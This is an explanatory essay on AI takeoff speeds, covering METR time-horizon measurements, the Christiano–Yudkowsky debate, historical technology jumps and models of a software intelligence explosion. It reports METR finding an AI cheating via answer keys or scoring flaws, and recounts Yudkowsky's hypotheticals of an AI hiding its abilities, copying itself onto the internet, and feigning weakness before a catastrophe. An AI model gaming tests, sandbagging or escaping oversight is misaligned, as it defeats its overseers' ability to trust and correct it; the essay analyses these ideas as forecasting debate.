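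The time horizon magnifies small differences in reliability between AIs that rarely fail. An AI that fails at 1 percent of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. If it fails at only 0.5 percent, it has the same chance of completing 138, so an improvement of half a percentage point doubles the horizon.

However, the step model is too simple for METR's data. It predicts that the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of METR's paper, put the ratio at about a fifth in METR's original results, and for Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth. Failures seem to cluster on particular tasks instead of occurring at random, which fits GPT-5's record of always passing some tasks and always failing others.

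ARC-AGI-3 looks less abrupt on another scale. Between March and July the best score rose by 30 points in four months, and between July and September by 33 points in six weeks, which looks like a threefold acceleration. But consider the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. They went from 0.005 to 0.43 in the first period and from 0.43 to 1.7 in the second. In both periods they roughly tripled every month. If odds triple every month from a starting score of 0.5 percent, the monthly scores are:

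0.5%, 1.5%, 4%, 12%, 29%, 55%, 79%, 92%.

The growth rate is constant, but the score hardly moves at first, gains up to 26 points a month in the middle, and slows again near the top. The rapid rise is therefore not by itself evidence of a discontinuity. But the calculation can't prove that progress was steady, because there are only three data points and the score may not behave exactly like a success rate.

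The choice of pass mark can also change how fast progress appears. Between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 two months later, the 50 percent horizon doubled from 5.9 to 12 hours, while the 80 percent horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes.

Donahue found that METR's 50 percent horizons, when plotted on a logarithmic scale, mostly track an index built like Epoch's. A gain of a fixed number of index points then multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, so the same progress can appear as a straight line on the index and as exponential growth in the horizon. Marcus made a similar point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when METR's chart of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed many people in May 2026, noting that the model was not far off the existing trend on Epoch's index.

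### When a test runs out of hard tasks

To find the point where an AI fails half the time, a test needs plenty of tasks that the AI can't do. METR's set no longer has enough. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an error range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. If Mythos had passed 16 hours when Anthropic released it in April, the horizon doubled from 8 to 16 hours in about two months, but the error range also allows a horizon barely above 8 hours.

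METR enlarged the task set in January, but in its February progress report METR (2026) already described it as nearly saturated. Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only 5 and relied on estimates for the rest. By its analysis, about a fifth of such estimates are off by more than a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimates tend to be overestimated, so the measured time horizons of the best models are probably too high. METR roughly guesses that a correction would lower them by about 30 percent, but it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60 percent reduction.

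Marcus proposes a higher pass mark, such as 80 or 95 percent success. The existing tasks are still hard enough at those levels, and he thinks reliability matters more than occasional success. But a higher pass mark is sensitive to different errors. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the curve fitted to them was steeper. To measure a 99 percent horizon, METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

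An AI may also cheat by finding the answer key or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches for such attempts with software and has people review them, but in June 2026 it could not give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating. Counting those attempts as successes credits the AI with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

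These problems stem from the lack of a natural unit of difficulty. Human time is an imperfect unit because people also fail at long tasks, and METR's curve compares AI with a fixed 50 percent success rate rather than with how often people succeed. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses human success rates instead and gets a horizon of more than 800,000 years. That horizon is the point where the AI and human success curves cross, which can be almost anywhere when the curves fall at nearly the same rate. The result is absurd as a forecast, but it shows how much the familiar figure of a few hours depends on the choice of a fixed 50 percent threshold.

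AI progress can also be measured in money. In July 2026 METR introduced an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 of labor on each 1 percent gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between zero and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 made no real progress, while Claude Opus 4.8 found a gain of about 1.5 percent.

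This measure counts partial progress and doesn't run out of hard tasks as long as the training program can still get faster. But the figures for human effort come from interviews with two contributors and an AI's estimates, and the contest covers only one narrow problem.

### Test scores and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program can score them automatically, the AI doesn't have to deal with anyone else, and a mistake rarely does lasting damage. Witkin thinks these differences make the graph almost worthless. He also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR itself found that AI did worse on messier tasks.

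This limits what a horizon of 12 hours means, but it doesn't necessarily affect the intervals between one horizon length and the next. If AI's horizon on real work is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tests, it reaches each length 3.3 doublings later, or about fourteen months at 131 days per doubling, but the intervals stay the same. Something like this seems to hold across fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth rates in many kinds of task but very different horizon lengths. Horizons for using a computer through its screen and mouse were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a delay of roughly two years at the same pace.

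If the gap is widening, real-work milestones will be further apart than test milestones. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that the gap is widening. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

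Naam's evidence is more relevant to takeoff than another test would be, because it concerns the research work that AI would have to take over. But it covers four months at one company, and Anthropic has not published comparable data. Unlike in a fixed test, staff also choose which tasks to give an AI. They may hand over messier ones as it improves, which would lower its success rate even while its ability was rising. To separate changes in ability from changes in the tasks, a company would have to give every new model the same sample of its past projects.

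## Why progress might be gradual or sudden

Test scores measure only existing AI systems, and any trend in them can change, so both sides predict the later stages from arguments about how technologies develop. Christiano made the main case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which also contains his test of four-year and one-year doublings. Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section in September 2021, and the two then debated it.

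### Christiano's case: weaker versions come first

Christiano's argument has three premises:

- Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
- The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
- Investors can see how valuable such AI is, so many competitors pay to build each version about as soon as it becomes possible.

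If these hold, no single breakthrough produces a large jump, because systems nearly as good are already in use when it arrives. Suppose the final system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day. On Christiano's view, a system that could do so in a month would have existed years earlier and reached superintelligence first.

A worse version tends to come first because most things are easier to do badly than to do well. But the argument for gradual progress works only if the worse version comes years earlier. Yudkowsky agrees that a worse version will exist, but he gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, saying that a reactor that almost worked existed one hour before it.

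For progress to be gradual, usefulness also has to decline gently as ability declines. It drops sharply when a job has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. He thinks the second version was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes, but the first was not, even though it contained many of the same ideas.

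The reasoning behind the premise about investors is that if X dollars will buy an AI that can take over the world, then six months ago half of X would probably have bought one that could transform the world. Somebody would have bought it for the six months of enormous profits. This assumes that investors recognize the right technology, can raise the money, and have been increasing their spending gradually. Christiano said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research went from 100 billion dollars over its whole history to a trillion in a single year, since a jump in spending can cause a jump in results.

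The case for gradual progress also assumes that people will use AI in AI research as soon as it helps. If they refused for reasons unrelated to its ability and then suddenly changed their minds, Christiano would expect a hard takeoff. This could happen if a long ban on AI-run research ended overnight.

### Yudkowsky's case: some abilities matter only when they are complete

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful AI will have precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. He argues that no earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and that no cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with most of its design and a tenth of its transactions.

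One reason progress might be sudden is that some abilities have little effect until an AI can use them to improve itself. Yudkowsky describes a lab that uses an AI in a dozen internal experiments, where it is mildly helpful. The next version is better at rebuilding AI systems, so the lab has it rebuild itself and gives the project ten times as much computation. The resulting AI learns to hide its abilities from its makers, builds a copy elsewhere on the internet and improves that copy until it is superintelligent. The first AI had almost no effect, even though it already had nearly all of the code. Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the story as his forecast. It works as a counterexample because it shows that Christiano's first premise can be true while his conclusion is false, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

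Another kind of threshold comes from incentives. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it does from its operators will do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but once it is certain it can hide everything, it can act. A gradual improvement in its ability to hide can therefore cause a sudden change in its behavior. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best plan is to spend the next year looking less capable than it is, so observers would see progress slow down shortly before the catastrophe. The scenario requires that the AI already wants to deceive people and that nobody finds out for a year, so better methods of detecting deception would weaken this part of Yudkowsky's case.

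Institutions can create a threshold too. Yudkowsky expects regulators to keep weaker AI from changing much, as his examples of vaccines and housing were meant to show. He thinks inventions succeed in the economy only if they are clever enough to get around the rules. A digital currency slightly better than e-gold, an early attempt, would have been just as illegal, so success required inventing Bitcoin. By the same logic, AI has little effect until it can bypass governments altogether.

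World output has stayed on its old trend since 2021, as he predicted. But AI revenue has grown rapidly, which shows that AI companies had plenty to sell without waiting for permission.

### Yudkowsky's complaint about the essay

Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth followed by everyone's sudden death, so he rejected the essay's claim that his side forecasts an economic explosion. He also objected to its claim that a slow takeoff means large effects sooner. That claim assumes that both kinds of takeoff reach superintelligence at the same time, while he thinks the date depends on which view is right. In the graph he would draw, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches its own peak later. Measured from today, most of AI's effects would then come later in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

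His broadest complaint was about the burden of proof. He wrote that the essay treats smooth progress as the default, then shows that none of the arguments for a sudden takeoff is conclusive. An equally skilled writer could treat sudden progress as the default and find every argument against it inconclusive. This is a fair criticism of the essay's structure, and the way to answer it is to find out how often technologies have improved suddenly.

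### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of what he calls the brain technology of humans, but far less than 10 percent of the effect on the world. Scott Alexander adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

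Alexander also converts the timing into years of AI research, though he calls the comparison very forced. Humans and chimpanzees split from their common ancestor about seven million years ago. That is 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, which he uses as the starting point for evolution. He dates AI research from 1955. If AI crossed the same gap in 1.4 percent of the time between 1955 and his article, it would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about eleven months. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so this would be a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense.

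Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. A chimpanzee gains little from being able to do science, so evolution could go millions of years without making an easy improvement in that ability. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales soar when it finally sets one up, but no company that cared about profit would have left such a gap. AI developers do care whether their systems are useful, so Christiano expects them to make any easy improvement as soon as they can.

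That explains how a jump could occur in evolution without a similar jump in AI. Yudkowsky thinks this explanation leaves out what human evolution shows about the possible designs of minds. Evolution adds a few genes at a time, and it did not need many to turn an animal adapted to a chimpanzee's life into one that could build nuclear plants. Humans did not evolve to do nuclear engineering, but the brain that evolved to chip handaxes and outwit rivals was already general enough for it. He concludes that some modest change must bring a great many abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across it too.

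Christiano can accept all of this and still expect gradual progress. If generality is so useful, developers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it early, and the first general AI will be less capable than a person. Yudkowsky found that very plausible, but he asked what happens when somebody gives such a system a hundred times as much computation, and why it should take another five years to become dangerous.

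So the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show how long the weak stage of general AI lasts. If GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, counts as general, the weak stage has lasted six years. Yudkowsky would say it doesn't count. In 2021 he described GPT-3 as general in a "weirdly shallow" way, better than a chimpanzee at many tasks but less deeply intelligent. Alexander came to think that nobody should put much weight on the chimpanzee comparison.

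### Chain reactions and bombs

In a nuclear pile, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to, so after n generations an initial N neutrons have become N·k^n. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, 10,000 generations give very different results on either side of k = 1:

| Multiplication factor | Neutrons after 10,000 generations |
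|---|---|
| 0.999 | Almost certainly none |
| 1.000 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | About 22 million |

Christiano claims that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that mediocre self-improvement might correspond to a factor of 0.999, meaning that each improvement leads to slightly less than one further improvement. The next small advance would then push the factor above one, so that improvements multiply instead of dying out, and that advance might come within days.

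But a nuclear pile with a multiplication factor of 0.999 dies out if left alone, whereas human researchers keep improving AI even without its help. Christiano therefore expects AI to add to a process that is already growing. AI might double the field's speed, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. He thinks AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not when it can double its ability in ten seconds. Yudkowsky doubted that the field's speed could be measured, and asked what the vertical axis on a graph of it would be.

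Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy concerns a single pile going from inert to highly reactive, as Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. This is often confused with a separate jump, the enormous increase in the power of weapons. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight. The best explosive of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful, and the best of 1960 about 5 million times.

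The first nuclear bombs were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power relative to TNT, but perhaps not ahead of the trend in explosive power per dollar. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT to about twice as powerful, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT takes another 11.1 doublings, or about 5,600 years at that pace. This is a rough calculation, and AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a figure of about 7,000 years. It also finds no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence for this is weak.

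The jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons may have come from the physics or from a sudden rise in spending. Physicists mostly began to think that nuclear weapons were plausible around 1939. The Manhattan Project, which built the first ones, cost about 23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. This favors Christiano, because he doesn't expect a sudden rise in spending on AI. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the prospect of a jump may instead have caused the spending. A government that can see a huge jump ahead has no reason to spend a little every year on a project that gives no useful results until it has spent billions.

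Producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of developing nuclear weapons, according to the LessWrong discussion *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. One participant thinks people wrongly credit the suddenness of the advance entirely to the physics of a supercritical mass. Even with a sharp physical threshold, people first had to build the factories, which took years.

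### The first airplanes

Yudkowsky concedes that the Wright brothers had prototypes, but says none of them flew 80 percent slower. No powered airplane flew until the Wright Flyer did in 1903. Its effect on travel is a separate question. According to figures in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), the Wright Flyer had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships.

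The first airplane, in 1903, could fly only a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic takes a flight of about 1,600 miles. Airplanes got faster and flew farther over the next sixteen years, but they didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about sixteen hours, around four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts estimates that this jump in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean equaled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

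Intercontinental missiles also brought a sudden jump in progress in 1957. An unpowered projectile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent, so the first missile that could cross the Atlantic was bound to be much faster than any airplane. It cut the travel time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump.

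Both sides can cite these cases. Steady progress in range led to a sudden change in what people could do, as Yudkowsky says happens. But anyone who tracked the range of airplanes, and not just who held the Atlantic record, could have seen that progress. Likewise, before an AI system can finish any job worth paying for, its developer could track how long it can work without going wrong. But the warning lasts only as long as the component takes to improve, which was sixteen years for airplanes.

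### A missing insight

Yudkowsky also thinks AGI may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet or that only one group knows how to use. He cites the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The first AGI could be a system that barely works until somebody learns the right trick.

Christiano agrees that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he doesn't expect it at the frontier, because the leading projects have already used the easy tricks. In a discussion with Yudkowsky about AlphaGo, Christiano attributed its lead to a shift from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and thought the jump amounted to a few years of progress. He predicted that a graph of playing strength against research spending would look ordinary, though he admitted he didn't know the history in much detail.

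Yudkowsky objects that money rarely goes to exactly the right place. The world was spending heavily on transport when the Wright brothers built the airplane, and on military research when physicists built the first nuclear reactor. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret" for something that people could find out but few know. He reads Christiano's view as ruling out that anyone spends a billion dollars on the path to AGI before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks some industries do work this way, such as chip manufacturing, where progress is the sum of many small improvements, though he notes that even there the Taiwanese company TSMC was ahead of everyone else. He can imagine AGI arriving during an investment boom but doesn't accept this as the default.

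Investment in AI has so far fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. In 2021 Christiano described a future with trillions of dollars invested in AI, and probably trillions in revenue, before the end. Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Revenue is still far short of that, but Anthropic's spending commitments alone are close to a trillion dollars. Spending on this scale doesn't rule out a missing insight. Yudkowsky allowed that a trillion dollars might go into what looks like AI research while the decisive system is an odd prototype developed separately.

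The spending could make such a jump larger. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, another LessWrong discussion, mentions an argument by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg about a hardware overhang, where the world has far more computing power than the first AGI needs. Whoever finds the missing idea could then run an enormous number of copies of the AGI at once. If no such idea is missing, though, investment in data centers leaves less room for a sudden jump.

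In a later part of the 2021 discussions among Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky and others, Rob Bensinger asked why the history of innovation matters here, since an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as people without a huge amount of computation either exists or doesn't. History can inform a guess about whether it exists, even though it can't change the answer. If researchers have tried thousands of new ideas and nearly all had small effects, the next idea probably will too, but a low yearly chance of a large effect adds up over decades.

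### Language models as the wrong path

Steven Byrnes, who disputed Christiano's use of AI revenue, applies a version of the missing-insight view to present systems. He thinks language models mostly recombine concepts from the text they learned from. AGI, as he understands it, must be able to work through problems it gets stuck on. To do that, it has to invent concepts no human has thought of, notice and repair contradictions in its own beliefs, and keep the results permanently so that it can build on them. He suspected that a language model left to do this in a loop would soon go wrong. He thought superintelligence might arrive within a couple of years of people learning how to build a system that doesn't.

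If Byrnes is right, the smooth curves for language models measure progress in a different technology from the one that would lead to AGI, so their slope doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive.

Even if a large enough neural network can compute any function, including whatever a brain computes, training won't necessarily find that network. The reply to Byrnes that larger models must eventually match the brain therefore fails. Recent results are a better reply. In 2023 he mostly expected language models to level off at assisting skilled people, and GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath suggest that it can do more than assist. But FrontierMath doesn't test the ability Byrnes thought was missing, which is to keep what was learned from one problem and build on it for months. A test of that ability would do more to resolve this dispute than another set of hard problems.

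### How often technologies have jumped

Analogies are easy to find for both gradual and sudden progress, and Alexander calls trading them "reference class tennis". A survey of many technologies should be less prone to cherry-picking, and AI Impacts spent several years on one. The survey called a jump large if it equaled more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

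The survey found large, robust jumps in 12 of 38 trends (32 percent). Ten events caused these jumps, some in more than one trend. The sizes below come from AI Impacts (2015), a page the project updated until 2021.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 100 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
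| The steamship *Great Eastern*, about 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
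| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

AI Impacts (2019) went looking for jumps, so the 32 percent is not an estimate of how often technologies in general jump. It gathered around ninety suggestions from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and image searches for abrupt graphs. It then favored trends that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily available data.

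A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and that people suggest half of those but only 2 percent of the rest. The sample would then contain 10 trends with a jump and about 20 without, so a third of the sample would have jumped, compared with 2 percent of all trends. Grace therefore treats the 32 percent as an upper bound at best. Still, she ended the project thinking that jumps are more common than she had believed at the start, partly because her team kept coming across jumps it wasn't looking for.

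Large jumps occurred in 11 of 16 trends in a product's individual features, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the 6 trends that roughly measured what the product was for. This pattern follows from Christiano's argument, because competitors work hard to improve what customers pay for and may neglect the rest. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could hit nothing smaller than a city, and the Germans used it mainly to frighten people. The first telegraph cable was faster than ships only for messages of up to about 1,400 words, because it took 16 hours to send 98 words. Six trends are too few to establish a rule, though, and nuclear weapons show that a jump in a single feature can matter enormously.

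The size of the ship's jump also depends on the curve one expects. The figure of about 400 years assumes that ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. The record for British warships fits a hyperbola better, and against that curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbolic growth did not continue, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for forty years. Forecasters who expect AI progress to speed up would similarly see smaller jumps in it than those who expect a steady rate.

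The probability these counts imply for AI depends on whether jumps are measured per year or as a share of progress. A trend in the survey had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, or about 1 percent over a decade. But around 14 percent of all progress came in such jumps. A takeoff would pack a great deal of progress into a few years, so 14 percent is the more sensible starting point, though it is probably too high because of how the trends were chosen.

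Two of the trends were in AI, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years. The image-recognition record is weak evidence, however, because it covered only two years before the breakthrough in question. Across all the trends, fifteen had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor of 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward rather than a return to the old trend.

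### The search for a bet

Christiano wanted to replace the analogies with predictions. He first said that forecasts for 2015 to 2020 based on Yudkowsky's views would have been much more wrong than right. Yudkowsky thought that, on a scale from Hanson's views to his own, those years had landed even further toward his end than he expected. Since they couldn't agree about the past, Christiano asked for bets on 2025.

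Christiano and Yudkowsky considered a bet on the income of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Christiano guessed that this income would quickly reach some level below 10 million dollars a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky was willing to consider betting on any other outcome, because neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two years would have surprised him. On Christiano's path, a tool that earned 10 million dollars in 2022 would earn 160 million in 2026. AI coding tools almost certainly earn far more than that now, so his guess was too low. This doesn't show that income jumped, because smooth growth can also be fast. The two also couldn't agree on how to measure a jump. Slow adoption would smooth out the income from a sudden advance, and competition could keep income low even if the tool was very valuable.

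The deeper obstacle was that Yudkowsky expected few events before the end that would distinguish the two views. Christiano concluded that if Yudkowsky is right about regulation, even someone who can end the world might be unable to earn much money first, which removed the most obvious thing to measure. Christiano later proposed a bet about growth that Yudkowsky could collect on while there was still time. Yudkowsky would win if world output grew by 50 percent in a year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before. Yudkowsky listed events that he thought fit Christiano's world better than his own, including ordinary good programmers earning 10 million dollars a year and a company spending 10 trillion on training one model. Christiano didn't expect programmers to earn that much, and he expected the training spending only after the dangerous period.

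Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that gives secondary-school students six hard problems each year. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025.

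In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced gold-medal-level results. It was briefly unclear whether these met the terms. Christiano noted on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes said "end of 2025" and sometimes meant an AI built before that year's contest. The market eventually resolved to yes, and a commenter reports that Christiano confirmed it.

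The win is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, as Christiano had calculated beforehand. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability, so an observer who trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84. Neither thought gold was likely, and someone who had given it 80 percent would have gained far more than Yudkowsky did.

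Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and what people choose to work on, and less on gradually scaling up models. That is a big change for one contest, and he gave good reasons to discount it. He had no experience in the field and no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so the result couldn't test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. Theorem proving also isn't worth enough money to test whether investors rush in wherever they see value. He also thought that he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods.

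The way AI reached gold fits Christiano's argument better than the forecast did. A weaker version did come first. In July 2024, one year before gold, an AI reached silver-medal standard, taking up to three days on some of the problems.

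## How fast progress could go once AI does AI research

Weaker versions of AI come first, but that doesn't limit how soon stronger ones follow. How soon they follow depends increasingly on how much of the research AI does itself. Much of the current disagreement about takeoff is therefore about the software feedback loop, in which better AI does more AI research and so improves AI software without new hardware.

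The loop can start gradually and finish very fast. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share s of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project goes 1 / (1 − s) times as fast:

| AI's share of the work | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising AI's share of research work from 10 to 50 percent less than doubles the pace, but raising it from 90 to 99 percent makes research ten times as fast. AI could therefore take over research for years without speeding it up much. Once AI does everything, human speed no longer limits the pace, which then depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this question using nuclear piles as an analogy, and economists have since expressed it in quantities they can try to measure.

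### When the loop accelerates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

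Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but here the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty does.

The general version has two variables, the level of software S and the research effort R:

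growth rate of S = k · R^a / S^b

Here k is a constant. The exponent a describes how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress, but a is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b describes how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better.

When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R is proportional to S, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research. Replacing R with S, and adjusting the constant, gives

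growth rate of S = k · S^(a − b).

Growth speeds up only if a is greater than b. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if a is smaller, growth slows down. The usual way to express this is the ratio r = a / b, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before, which is the same as 2^(a(1/r − 1)). With a = 1, that is about 71 percent as long when r is 2, and 1.35 times as long when r is 0.7. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next ones are as follows:

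| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 21 days | 30 days | 40 days |
| Third | 15 days | 30 days | 54 days |
| Fourth | 11 days | 30 days | 73 days |
| Fifth | 7.5 days | 30 days | 98 days |
| Total for a 32-fold improvement | 12 weeks | 5 months | 10 months |

If r is 2, the equation gives infinitely good software after about 102 days, so it must stop being accurate before then. But even if r is 0.7, software improves 32-fold in ten months. So even if the loop eventually slows down, progress can be very fast for most of a year, when AI can already do all AI research.

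### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work. If software and human research effort have both grown at steady rates, the two effects in the equation must have balanced, so a times the growth rate of effort equals b times the growth rate of software. This makes r the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, which is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

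Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is very rough. It comes from dividing a 28 percent yearly gain in efficiency by the 7 percent yearly growth in American programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant field, but its estimates range from 0.8 to 2.4, so even there r could be below 1. After allowing for gains that these figures leave out, they guessed that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing.

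Davidson and Thomas Houlden made the adjustments explicit in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
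| Researchers lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Ideas are harder to find by the time AI automates research | 1.2 |

The corrections nearly cancel out, but each is a judgment. The largest one doubles r. Davidson and Houlden chose that factor because small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If the other steps stay in proportion, a factor of 1.7 gives a final r of 1.0, the dividing line between accelerating and slowing progress, and a factor of 2.5 gives 1.5. Whether progress accelerates can therefore depend on which kind of study one trusts.

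### Forethought's simulations

Davidson and Houlden used this value of r to simulate what happens after AI automates AI research completely. They assume that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips and never pauses for safety checks or legal advice. The results depend mainly on three inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
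|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
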